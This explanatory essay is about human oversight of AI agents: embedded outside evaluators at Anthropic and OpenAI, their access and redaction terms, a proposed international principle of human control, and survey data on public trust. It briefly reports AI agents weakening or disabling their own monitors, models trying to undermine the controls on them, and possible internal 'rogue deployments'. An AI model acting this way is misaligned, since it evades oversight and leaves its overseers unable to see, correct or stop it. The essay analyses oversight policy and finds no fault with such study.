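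An organisation can also vary human review by type of action. If only 20 of the 10,000 actions are serious and irreversible, such as deleting a live database, a person could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. People may also object more readily when the requests are few and substantial, as Claude Code's users do with its plans. Utah's prescribing pilots instead change the arrangement over time, from approval of every prescription to a doctor's review of a sample.

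### Outsiders who test the monitor

Tests by the developer won't reassure people who distrust the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done some testing as an outsider. It reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic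 can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

METR's report of 5 November shows how much that power can matter, although it was about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not about monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

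METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. That is better than trusting Anthropic's, since METR has less to gain from a favourable conclusion. METR has also published unwelcome findings before. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", though not robust ones.

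OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
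- METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of a monitor.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

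*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Transluce's terms are stricter about publication. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. Outsiders can't test these models themselves. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public will have to rely on the committee to act on them.

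The six companies that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September have promised outside checks too (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, carried by the Jerusalem Post, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The listed commitments also don't specify what the auditors may see or publish.

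| Outside checkers | Access | Publication | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Risk assessments, with no company veto | Anthropic can require redactions; METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed areas, for six people over four months | Two reports | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what employees said |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests, for six weeks | One report | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
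| Auditors under the accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's programme disappointed some researchers because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and none of them can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

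The companies have good reasons for some of these limits. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Without that delay, attackers could learn from a report how to exploit a flaw in a monitor. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

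Evaluators' access to a company matters because even an excellent monitor can watch the wrong things. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model can't show whether the company's monitors cover every place it uses its AI, or how staff respond to a warning. Apollo has an interest in companies wanting more evaluators, but it is right on this point.

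### Does human control require a human in every decision?

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

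- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The guardrails seem to require only that a person can "step in," and an AI monitor could warn that person. If "always" meant that a person must approve each decision, people would have to spend weeks reading for every 10,000 actions or else let most of the harmful ones through.

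However, final authority over an AI system matters little if people can't use it. If an agent disables the monitor that people rely on for warnings, they won't know when to step in. OpenAI's agents have already weakened their monitors. A government that can't pay benefits without an AI system can't easily switch it off. An agent can also leak medical records faster than anyone can react, so people have to act beforehand, by keeping the agent away from the records or requiring approval to open them.

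Aviation made a similar choice. Pilots must obey a collision warning within seconds, but people certified the equipment, wrote the rule and can change it. On this reading, Burnham's principle requires people to take part in a few decisions and have a usable way to stop the rest.

That power has to cover each new version of the system. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham is most worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. If an AI company let such a system update its own monitor, people could keep the off switch without knowing how well the monitor worked.

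The principle also leaves open which humans should be in control. An engineer at an AI company who can shut down a model is a human in control, but voters can't remove that engineer. Burnham wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape AI's future. The outside evaluators don't provide public control, because none of the published terms appears to let them stop a model. An aviation regulator, by contrast, can ground an aircraft. Burnham's proposal doesn't yet settle who could stop a model. The AI Security Institute will publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting.

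### Whom would the public trust?

The American public doesn't clearly favour any one arrangement. The research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. When asked how important it is for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% gave a score of at least 6 out of 10, and 48% gave a 10.

The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a specific arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government got moderate support.

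The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but people who distrusted every option would also have chosen it. People who would trust an independent nonprofit such as METR, which wasn't on the list, might have chosen it too.

People who cared more about monitoring tended to prefer public or international bodies. For each extra point people gave the importance of monitoring on a ten-point scale, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, the odds of choosing the US government rose by about 12%, and the odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. This is only weak evidence against leaving oversight entirely to the companies that build AI, because operating a system is different from checking it. Someone could be happy for a company to run a model as long as a public agency inspected it.

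No published study seems to have described these divisions of labour and their error rates to the public and asked which ones people would accept. The closest evidence comes from other settings. FDA approval made people more willing to let an AI diagnose a rash, which suggests certification by a trusted regulator could help. But METR and Apollo are far less well known than the FDA and don't certify anything. Being able to adjust an algorithm also reassures its users, but the public won't be adjusting an AI company's monitor. No one seems to have measured whether people trust a monitor more after hearing that outsiders tested it, or less after hearing that the company redacted most of the key evidence.
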